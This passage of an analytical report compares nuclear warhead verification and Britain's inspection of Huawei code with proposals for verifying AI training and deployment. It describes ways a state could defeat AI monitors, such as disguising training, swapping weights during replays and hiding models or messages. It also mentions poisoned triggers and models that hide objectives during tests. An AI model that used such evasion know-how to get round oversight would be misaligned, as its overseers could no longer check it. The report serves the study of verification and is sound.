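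A host can easily allow a test that shows an object is not a warhead, because the object has no warhead secrets to reveal. Proving that a container holds a genuine warhead is much harder, and inspectors would need that proof if a treaty required states to dismantle warheads. The radiation that shows a warhead is real also carries information about the amount and arrangement of its plutonium or uranium.

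### Information barriers

The proposed answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and shows only whether the object passed. The host must be sure that the device cannot leak the measurement, even if it breaks down, and the inspector needs to know that a pass results from the measurement and not from a hidden switch pressed by the host. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) review about 30 years of attempts and conclude that no system has ever satisfied both sides.

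In the Trilateral Initiative, a large effort that ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways for the Agency to check material from dismantled weapons. To support it, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes of an object, which are properties with agreed thresholds, such as containing at least a certain amount of plutonium. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results and communicated with the user. An inspector would have had to examine all five to rule out a hidden switch. The attribute method can also accept an object that isn't a warhead, since a plain lump of plutonium might meet the same thresholds.

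The alternative is for the device to measure a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, store the result as a template, and compare later objects with it. Inspectors can get a genuine warhead by picking one at random from missiles already in service, where a state is unlikely to have mounted fakes. Comparing an object with a template takes only a simple detector and a few minutes, while attribute measurements can take hours. But the template is itself secret, and the two sides have to keep the inspectors from seeing it and the host from tampering with it.

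Designing an inspection device jointly can help both sides trust it. In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first joint development of an information barrier by a state with nuclear weapons and one without. One of their two prototypes could detect cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material, and the other measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The two countries published the software and the circuit plans. A Norwegian engineer could therefore check the design, but would still need to know that the chips in the finished box worked as the plans specified.

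Inspectors can take apart copies of the box, but not the one that measured a real warhead, because the host would fear that it retained some trace of the measurement. Suppose North, whose warheads South wants to check, builds 20 identical devices. The two sides pick one at random for the measurement, and South takes ten of the others home to examine. If North has rigged one device, the chance that it is the one in use is 1 in 20. If North has rigged two, the chance that one is in use and the other escapes examination is 2/20 × 9/19, or about 4.7%. Rigging more lowers North's chances further. North therefore has at most a 5% chance of success, provided that South's engineers can recognise a rigged device, which they might not be able to do if it contains a modern processor with billions of transistors.

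### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser chose a processor made before anyone could have planned to cheat with it. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor. Both were made in the early 1980s, and the processor's design is older. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors and runs at about 1 MHz, while their previous prototype ran Linux at 866 MHz.

They give two reasons why rivals should find an old chip easier to trust. It has so little capacity that there is almost no room for a hidden program. It is also implausible that a manufacturer 40 years ago built in a weakness suited to an inspection device nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip closely enough to reconstruct its whole circuit, and one project has built a working copy from individual transistors. Up to ten billion may have been made, so both sides could buy their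 own.

The detector is a sodium-iodide crystal that gives off a flash of light for each gamma ray, and a tube that turns the flash into a voltage pulse. One added circuit card powers the tube. Another measures the height of each pulse, which shows the gamma ray's energy, and the Apple sorts the pulses into 256 energy levels. Gamma rays from thorium welding rods, wrapped around the crystal, have a known energy, and the software uses them to set its scale. After 262,144 pulses the software merges the 256 levels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template. For each bin it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the template's count, then adds up the 12 results:

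χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. If a bin held 20,000 counts in the template and 20,400 in the measurement, it would add 8 to the total. If the measurement were 21,500, the bin would add about 112, and the object would fail on that bin alone because the prototype rejects any total above 100. Kütt and Glaser set that limit arbitrarily. Real parties would have to negotiate one that allowed for the warheads' ages and small manufacturing differences.

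They tested the device on small laboratory sources. The genuine item was a pair of cobalt-60 sources, and the false one was the same pair plus a weak caesium-137 source. In 150 measurements of each, the scores clearly separated the two. At 2,000 pulses a second, a typical rate for a treaty inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The software is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to read line by line.

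Despite its simplicity, the old computer produced a spectrum nearly identical to that of a modern detector system, because the crystal limits the sharpness of the measurement more than the electronics do. However, Kütt and Glaser had merged the modern system's 4,096 levels into 256 for the comparison, which removed some of its advantage.

| Choice | What it cost | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 6502 processor | The device misses any gamma ray that arrives within about 50 millionths of a second of the last one | Both sides can compare the chip with a known circuit |
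| 256 energy levels, merged into 12 bins | Fine detail in the spectrum | Arithmetic that a very short program can do |
| Template instead of attributes | A secret record that the parties have to guard | A cheap detector and a measurement of minutes |

In the experiment, nobody measured a warhead or any weapon material, or tried to cheat the device. The caesium added a separate peak to the spectrum, whereas a carefully made decoy might differ from a real warhead in subtler ways. As well as the 6502, inspectors would need to check the newer commercial parts on the cards, including a ready-made power module and the chip that turns voltages into numbers. Someone could put a modern chip inside an old-looking case, so Kütt and Glaser plan to examine the processors with high-resolution X-rays. They are also considering storing the template on punched cards, because people can see the holes.

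### Where a cruder instrument was enough

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted weak instruments when these were enough for the measurement they needed. A rough neutron count can distinguish one warhead from three, and the edges in an X-ray image can show the length of a rocket stage. More precise instruments would have been harder to agree on because they would also have revealed more, so the two countries capped the resolution at Magna.

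If the neutron readings looked wrong, INF inspectors could also have the Soviets open the canister, and seeing the outside of an SS-25 revealed little. Opening a warhead to settle a doubt would reveal its design, so inspectors would have to be able to trust an information barrier's result without that check. This may explain why the INF detectors went into use within two years of the treaty, while states have still not adopted an information barrier for warheads.

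Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast the SS-20 case with AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance, and that research on interpreting neural networks cannot yet supply one.

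A crude instrument might still be enough to answer a narrow question about an AI system. For example, a simple device on the cable might show South whether any order can reach North's missiles without passing through a switch that a person operates. The device could not show what North's system would do in a blockade. South also could not settle a doubt the way the INF inspectors did, by looking inside, because the system's weights are opaque.

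Old chips would not help with the larger question either. A 1 MHz processor that needed ten steps to read each weight would take about 22 hours to read a modest network of 8 billion one-byte weights once, before doing any calculation with it. The small proof checker in davidad's plan is closer in size to the programs such a chip can run, although the certificate it had to check might be far too long.

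## Huawei's source code under British inspection

Experts from two rival states could read all the software in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector. British inspectors had far more to read when they examined telecoms equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company their government did not fully trust. Huawei opened its source code to them in 2010. Seven years passed before they could show, for even one product, that the code they were reading was the code Huawei shipped.

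### Who ran the inspection

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after BT chose it for a network upgrade in 2004, and Vodafone, EE, O2 and other operators also bought from it. The government worried about the risk to national security, and in 2010 it agreed on arrangements with the company. That November, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, but the staff's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. His staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which made hiring difficult. According to the board's *Annual Report 2016*, the centre received 359 applications from April to December 2015 and made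 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one later withdrew. The centre had 30 staff in 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019.

The staff tested some products alone and others as part of a particular operator's network. They sent their findings to the British authorities, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until the networks were safe, and they did so in 2019. The code stayed in a building that Huawei had approved for storing it.

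The oversight board began in 2014, after a parliamentary committee asked for closer supervision of the centre. Its first chairman was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who went on to run the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, at the government's expense, and found no major problem. The centre's later findings were severe, which is better evidence of its independence than the audits.

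### From source code to installed software

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a device runs. Binaries are very hard for people to read, so inspectors want the source code. But a company could show them harmless source code and install a binary built from different source code.

To rule this out, the inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the installed binary. If the two match, or the inspectors can explain every difference, they have shown binary equivalence. Some differences are harmless, such as the build time that a compiler may write into the file, so two builds of the same 10-million-byte program might differ in 20 bytes. If they differed in 200,000 bytes scattered through the file, a hidden change of a few hundred bytes could be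 among them, and nobody would have time to check them all. Engineers avoid this by making builds reproducible, so that the same source code and tools always give the same binary.

Binary equivalence checks can miss a backdoor added by the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a rigged compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it compiles without leaving any trace in their source code. Huawei promised in 2016 to supply its build tools along with its code. If those tools had been rigged, the centre's own build would have contained the same backdoor as the installed binary, and the two would have matched.

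### Nine years of trying

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, it failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In 2013 a government review praised Huawei's cooperation and called the centre the best way to keep "complete access" to the company's products and code. Huawei did not promise the full code until December 2016, and it finished sending it in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

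Huawei's reason for sending only part of the code is plausible, since the British operators did not use the rest. But a company that wanted to hide something could have sent the same part and given the same reason.

The board's verdicts changed once it looked closely at how Huawei built its software:

| Report | Products evaluated in the previous year | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
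| 2015 | 5 | Not shown | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | 10 | Not shown | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 27 | One product of four in a trial | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Checks on the other three unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality |

The board's *Annual Report 2017* described the missing source code but still concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. That conclusion looks generous in hindsight, because the inspectors had not yet linked any of the code they had read to a product in use.

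For the trial, Huawei's engineers and the centre picked four products from different parts of the company's range and tried to make their builds reproducible. The board's *Annual Report 2018* reported that they had succeeded with one, after a great deal of work. The board expected all the remaining products to follow by mid-2020. The successful product was a piece of broadband equipment, but a year later no operator had been able to install the reproducible version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have.

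The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why progress was so slow. Huawei's engineers built software on virtual computers that still contained code from earlier builds. Some of their tools were long out of date, and some gave a different result each time. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign its whole build process instead of repairing one product at a time.

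Huawei simplified the process for some products, and by the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. Each was still a special project, whereas the NCSC wanted Huawei's normal way of making software to produce equivalence routinely. Huawei promised equivalence for every network product sold in Britain from December 2020. Volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, have made most of its software reproducible, so the method works when builders plan for it. Huawei, however, was trying to add it to a build process that its own engineers did not fully control.

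### Copies of copies

Equivalence shows which source code produced a binary, but not whether that code is good. The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The earlier version had 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt data, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. If researchers found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei might have had to repair it in hundreds of places.

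The later version had 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, a large improvement. But it still contained code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

The centre also looked at how the base station copied data in memory. A safe copying function takes the size of the destination and does not write past its end. An unsafe function that copies 300 bytes into a 256-byte space overwrites the next 44 bytes, and an attacker may be able to use this overwriting to take control of the device. On one circuit board that handled data from outside, the inspectors found more than 5,000 calls to safe versions of a common copying function and more than 600 to unsafe versions. Huawei's own rules had forbidden the unsafe versions since 2013.

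Huawei also depended on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose normal support in 2020. Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. Operators and Huawei had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with. The inspectors understood this defect well, but they could not remove it quickly from equipment spread across the country.

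Huawei responded by promising to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. In 2019 the board called this a proposed budget for activities the company had not yet specified. A year later it noted that similar promises, going back to 2012, had brought no visible improvement.

### Bad engineering or concealment

Some of the code was misleading. Huawei's developers had defined functions that had safe-looking names and accepted a size limit, but the definitions told the compiler to discard the limit and use the unsafe function. Someone checking the calls in the source code would not have seen that the device ran the unsafe function. The board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

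In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that switched off other protective checks. The NCSC blamed this on a lack of security awareness. An engineer who wanted to give an intelligence service a way in could have added the same command and, if anyone noticed, claimed to have been careless.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference, and the board's reports describe no backdoor ordered by the Chinese state. That judgement applied only to the defects the centre had found, and could not cover software that the centre had not linked to its source code, which in early 2019 was nearly all of the software. Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors, which was much more than the board had claimed.

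The cause of the flaws made little practical difference to an operator, because other states could also exploit them. The cause would matter much more under an agreement between rivals, where one side has to decide whether the other has cheated or made a mistake.

### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the government allowed operators to keep using suppliers it considered high-risk, under certain conditions. One was that the NCSC have a plan for managing each supplier's risks, and the plan for Huawei relied on the Banbury centre. The board had already published two reports offering only limited assurance, so its findings alone had not persuaded ministers to exclude the company.

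In May the United States tightened its export rules to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The British government reviewed the effect and on 14 July announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC also advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The oversight board had no part in these decisions.

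The earlier findings probably still mattered. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because the centre had spent years learning the defects of the equipment already in use. Huawei had begun replacing American components in 2019, and the centre expected to need much more hardware work to understand the new designs. If Huawei's software had been well organised and its builds reproducible, the inspectors would have had more time for the new hardware.

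The American sanctions also hampered the inspection. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it came under the same trade restrictions and had trouble obtaining testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the American list.

### Centres at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Other companies have offered governments a more limited view of their code. Microsoft began letting governments read Windows source code in 2003, and China was among the first to join. It later opened transparency centres in several countries where officials can examine its products. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018, the year after the United States ordered its federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky software. Visitors there can examine the code and build the software to compare it with the released version. The United States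 nevertheless banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024. Antivirus software updates itself constantly and has access to nearly everything on a computer, so its users have to trust future updates as well as the code that has been inspected.

Both companies mainly offer visits, whereas Huawei paid for a permanent team that could test copies of working British networks. Even that team struggled with the number of software versions. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators, because Huawei's updates changed so much of the software. An agreement on inspectable systems would therefore need to limit how many versions each side may run. Inspectors of trained AI models would face a related problem, because they would have to link a set of weights to the training that produced it (see "Checking that the declared AI was the one trained and run").

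Britain's experience probably overstates how hard the check has to be, because Huawei had not designed its build process with inspection in mind. But Britain had advantages that a rival state would lack. Huawei wanted British customers, so it accepted inspectors with intelligence clearances and let the NCSC choose which products they examined. Even then, six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020 arrived late, and a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. A state inspecting a rival's military AI could not respond to poor cooperation by buying from another supplier, as British operators could.

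## Checking that the declared AI was the one trained and run

British inspectors needed seven years to match one Huawei product to its source code. An AI system's weights are harder to trace to their origin, because they depend on data and months of computation as well as code. If North promises South that its naval AI has a legible architecture, South has to check that the model it sees came from the declared design, code and data, and that North isn't running an undeclared system instead.

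In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide each of these checks in two. For declared work, inspectors confirm that North produced its models and outputs as claimed, then test whether those models and outputs meet the agreed rules. For undeclared work, inspectors account for the use of every known data centre, then look for hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of the four checks. If three would each catch a breach 95% of the time and the fourth only 10%, South's chance of catching North would be 10%.

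Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

| Layer | What it would give inspectors | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker | Simple versions are common, but owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | The data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Owners could add some versions to existing chips |
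| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with re-run work | The re-running needs computers that both sides trust | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The number and loyalty of accomplices | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Has precedents |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily confirm it | Has precedents |

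They expect that a determined state could get around the chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

### Re-running random pieces of training

During training, a developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them. Before South chooses what to check, North hands over a fingerprint of every checkpoint, of the code, and of the data in the order it was used, so that North can't change them later. South then picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the second.

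If 1% of the segments break the declaration, South has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one by checking 300 at random. That chance is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or 100,000. It depends much more on the share of bad segments. If only 0.1% are bad, 300 checks give South a 26% chance of finding one, and it would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If the training happened at a site South doesn't know about, sampling the declared run won't reveal it, however many segments South checks.

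*PoTS* (2025) reports that an attacker could often plant a hidden trigger in a model by poisoning as little as 10% of the examples in a batch, the group a model learns from in one step. Its method, which checks training step by step, could detect poisoning at or above that level in most of the language models it studied.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the inspector's work by having the trainer's computers do the re-running. Its software takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. A cheater can keep the fingerprint unchanged only by altering many weights, which makes the replay more likely to catch the change. On a model with 100 million parameters, the system almost always detected swapped training data when there was enough of it to poison the model. For models of up to 2 billion parameters on two linked chips, training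 took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma built the system to make research results trustworthy, and it assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy the scrambled program that signs the records, which a state's intelligence service might be able to do.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar method to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The provider seals its records, and the auditor then chooses steps at random and re-runs each from the previous checkpoint. The working version lacks a public source of random numbers, which would show that nobody knew the choice in advance, and a proof that each batch came from the declared dataset. Both are part of the full design, and rivals would want them.

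Whoever does the re-running has to hold North's weights, code and data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say this takes a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such a data centre, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow. One system they cite takes up to a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 8 billion parameters would take up to 13 minutes per update.

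### What a term about design adds

Inspectors need only a count of operations to enforce a limit on compute, but to enforce a term about design they also have to read the training program to see what it does with those operations. If North promised a sparse network, they would look for the line that sets most weights to zero after each step. They would also look for the objective that the program rewards. If North promised not to train against the model's reasoning text, they could confirm that the reward does not depend on it. Often another trained network scores the answers, and South would then have to check how North trained that network too.

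North could also put the cheat in code that inspectors can read. An instruction that looks like a routine file load might, at one step out of a million, replace the weights with others that North trained elsewhere on an opaque design. Re-running that segment would repeat the replacement exactly, so the segment would pass. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to defeat re-running as an open research problem.

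They also limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Within that limit, they say, inspectors could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing. A promise that a system has no opaque part may be unverifiable for the same reason.

Testing the finished model would be much cheaper than any of this. But Seth and Sankarapu accept tests only as evidence of what a model can do, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as one that never had it. They cite an exercise in which several teams looked for an objective planted in a model. The teams with tools for reading the network did much better than the team that was denied the training data. Re-running the training would at least give South's inspectors the data.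 But an unwanted objective can also emerge from training that North declared honestly. Re-running that training would only reproduce the objective, so South would have to find it by reading the model.

### Confirming which model gave an answer

If South accepts the training records, it can compare fingerprints of the trained weights and the weights on North's ships, but it still needs to know that those weights produced a particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test for this. The verifier takes a batch of questions and answers, recomputes each token with a trusted copy of the model, and scores how far the provider's choice departs from the expected one. Rounding causes small departures, while a wrong model, coarser arithmetic or different settings should cause larger ones.

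A dishonest operator could also pass off hidden messages or extra computation as rounding noise, and statistical tests can limit this but not eliminate it, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The remedy is to reproduce every bit, which is possible because the noise depends mostly on things that stay fixed while a model runs, such as the hardware, the software versions and the weights. The exception is the number of requests that the computer processes together, which North would presumably have to log.

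North could also show South false questions and answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors have their own record of what went in and out. These taps make it harder to send out the results of a hidden model but do not directly stop anyone from running one. More taps on the internal network could capture the numbers that pass between chips. The proposal does not cover the search for secret transmitters.

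### Reading a chip's power supply

Sensors outside the chip don't depend on North's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Gargiulo then disguised training as inference (a trained model answering requests) in four ways. For three of the four disguises, a detector that had learned from the others caught at least 99% of the training.

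*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to detect undeclared training without examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it did permitted work, which meant answering requests or sitting idle, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. Inspectors could ignore alarms that don't appear on many chips at once, but they would then miss cheating on only a few chips.

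The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training (90 seconds) into the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely. An inspector would have had no warning, because the monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so testing it with some would not have revealed the problem. South would therefore have to control the recording session. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the monitor.

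Power is a much worse guide to how much computing a chip does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that one operation in a common number format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the numbers multiplied. An inspector with only a power meter has to accept 2.19 picojoules per operation as honest. If North does its declared work at 1.10, it saves 1.09 picojoules per operation, enough for two hidden operations in a simpler format, which can use as little as 0.51 each.

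The chip's speed limits this trick. In the worst case, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity (the figure can exceed 1 because the simpler format runs faster). In a test, they hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity on a chip that was about a fifth busy with declared work. If inspectors also re-ran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the calculated limit would fall to 0.34, but nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed. With every restriction they considered, including an assumption about what kind of model the hidden work runs, the limit falls to 0.059. They have not extended the calculation to many chips. If the 0.059 figure held across a 10,000-chip site, the hidden work could equal the capacity of 590 chips.

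A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses modelled power traces, not measured ones. In these traces, the power draw pulses at a regular rate during training but not during inference. A power system that filtered out a narrow band of frequencies around the pulse rate would remove this signal.

### How soon the other methods could be ready

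Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they survey need years of research. One exception they consider especially promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

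Ansari is less optimistic. He notes that no published work addresses how much a chip would slow down if a second processor handled all its traffic. The timetable he cites is longer partly because it is for metering built into new chips. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them. A state would be unlikely to rely on counters that its rival could alter.

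Inspections could begin at once. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both unclear. The number of people who know about a violation may explain much of the disagreement. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that it comes out that year is about 87% when 200 people know and about 10% when 10 people know. Training a large model in secret would take many people, but a few could run a small one.

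### Computers that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. This would help with new chips, but millions are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large buildings. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

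Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computers will be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. They also find that existing proposals focus less on this search than on monitoring known sites. They are more confident than Baker and colleagues about the known sites, reasoning that inspectors who remain in doubt can cut off the power. That would stop a violation, but an owner who agreed to a readable design in order to keep using AI would lose what they bargained for.

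### The opaque adviser

North could pass every check on its declared system and still let an opaque model decide. Suppose a readable AI recommends how North's navy should respond to incidents at sea, and South has re-run the AI's training, matched its weights and reproduced its answers. An opaque model running on eight chips in another ministry writes one of the declared inputs, a daily intelligence assessment. When that model's calculations favour an attack, the assessment describes South's fleet as preparing to fire. The readable AI reasons correctly from the assessment and recommends striking first, and South's inspectors find nothing wrong with its plan.

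At the satellite figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, the adviser uses 8 kilowatts, too little for any search from orbit to notice. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can exchange text with users but cannot join a training run elsewhere. The adviser's assessment, a few thousand bytes of text, would fit easily within that limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors or staff reports would reliably catch small deployments, because these use so little power and so few people. They think chip features and taps might do so, for example if North encrypted its strongest models so that only monitored chips could run them. But encryption would not affect a model that North trained in secret, or one whose developer had published the weights.

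North could also hide the opaque model inside the readable one. A network with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in an 8-gigabyte file, which the declared program might load as if it were a table of sensor corrections. An agreement would have to make the owner explain every large file and limit the size of any part that people cannot read. Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts, would exceed the size limit even without any deception, because most of it lies outside the readable module. An opaque model can also influence a readable one during training by writing the examples it learns from. Re-running the training would confirm that North used those examples but would not reveal where they came from.

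The readable design helps South here, because inspectors could replay past decisions with each input removed or changed in turn. If the recommendation followed the intelligence assessment nearly every time, whatever the radar showed, they would know which source to ask about. North's simplest way around this would be to remove the adviser from the system and have an officer read its advice on another screen, then enter it as a personal judgement. Chips, taps and sensors would record nothing unusual, and South would find out only if somebody in the room reported it.

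## Whether an AI can stay secure once an adversary knows its design

South's inspectors might see everything they asked for and confirm that North's naval AI is what North declared. They would also know enough to work out how to beat it. Armies faced the same problem with ciphers long before AI, because the enemy could capture the equipment.

### A cipher that the enemy may capture

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One is that the system, meaning its tables, code books and machines but not its key, must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that users can memorise the key and change it whenever they like. He argued that if many officers carried secret equipment, any battle could give it away.

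Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* describes this as still one of the main design principles of modern ciphers. A modern key might be 128 random bits. An enemy who knew the method and could try a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If a key leaks, the users can quickly replace it.

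A trained neural network has no obvious part that can stay secret while the rest is public. Its weights resemble a very long cipher key in that nobody could guess them, but to change them, the owner has to train the network again, which can take months, and the new network may have the same weaknesses. Every ship that carries the system carries the same weights, so an enemy who captured one ship would have the weights used on all of them. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the network to see what it will do, whereas a cipher key on its own reveals nothing about future messages.

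### Publishing a strategy and hiding the draw

Game theory does offer something like a key. In matching pennies, North and South each put down a coin. North wins 1 from South if the coins match, and South wins 1 from North if they differ. Suppose North decides by chance and publishes the odds it uses:

| North's published chance of heads | South's best reply | South's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
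| 50% | Either side | 0 |
| 60% | Tails | 0.2 |
| Any, but South sees the coin first | The opposite side | 1 |

This is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's minimax strategy is the one that makes its worst average result as good as possible, which here means playing heads or tails with equal probability. Publishing this strategy doesn't hurt North, because North chose it on the assumption that South would make its best reply. But if North reveals each actual draw in advance, it loses every round. The draw works like a cryptographic key, since it is random and North replaces it each time.

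The minimax guarantee is of little use in bargaining, where both sides lose if they fail to agree. Suppose North's AI sells surplus electricity and will accept any price above 40 a unit, while South's AI would pay up to 70. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near 55. If South reads the 40 in North's published objective, it can offer 41 and refuse to go higher. North's AI gains 1 a unit by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts, and North loses 14 a unit compared with a price of 55. The guarantee still holds, but it ensures only what North would get by walking away.

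If both sides published their limits, neither would have this advantage. North might also do better by publishing a policy instead of an objective. If South could confirm that North's system would refuse 54, its best reply would be to offer 55. But South could also publish a policy of never paying more than 45, and then there would be no sale.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Even in a zero-sum game, a player can safely publish its strategy only if that strategy is close to minimax. Go is zero-sum and both players see the whole board, but it has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a perfect strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far KataGo, the strongest public Go program, falls short of one. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any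 position but could not see its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

| What the attacker had | Who attacked | Opponent | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could run the opponent's network | Trained program | KataGo, 4,096 search steps per move | 97.3% |
| Could run the opponent's network | Trained program | KataGo, 10 million search steps per move | 72% |
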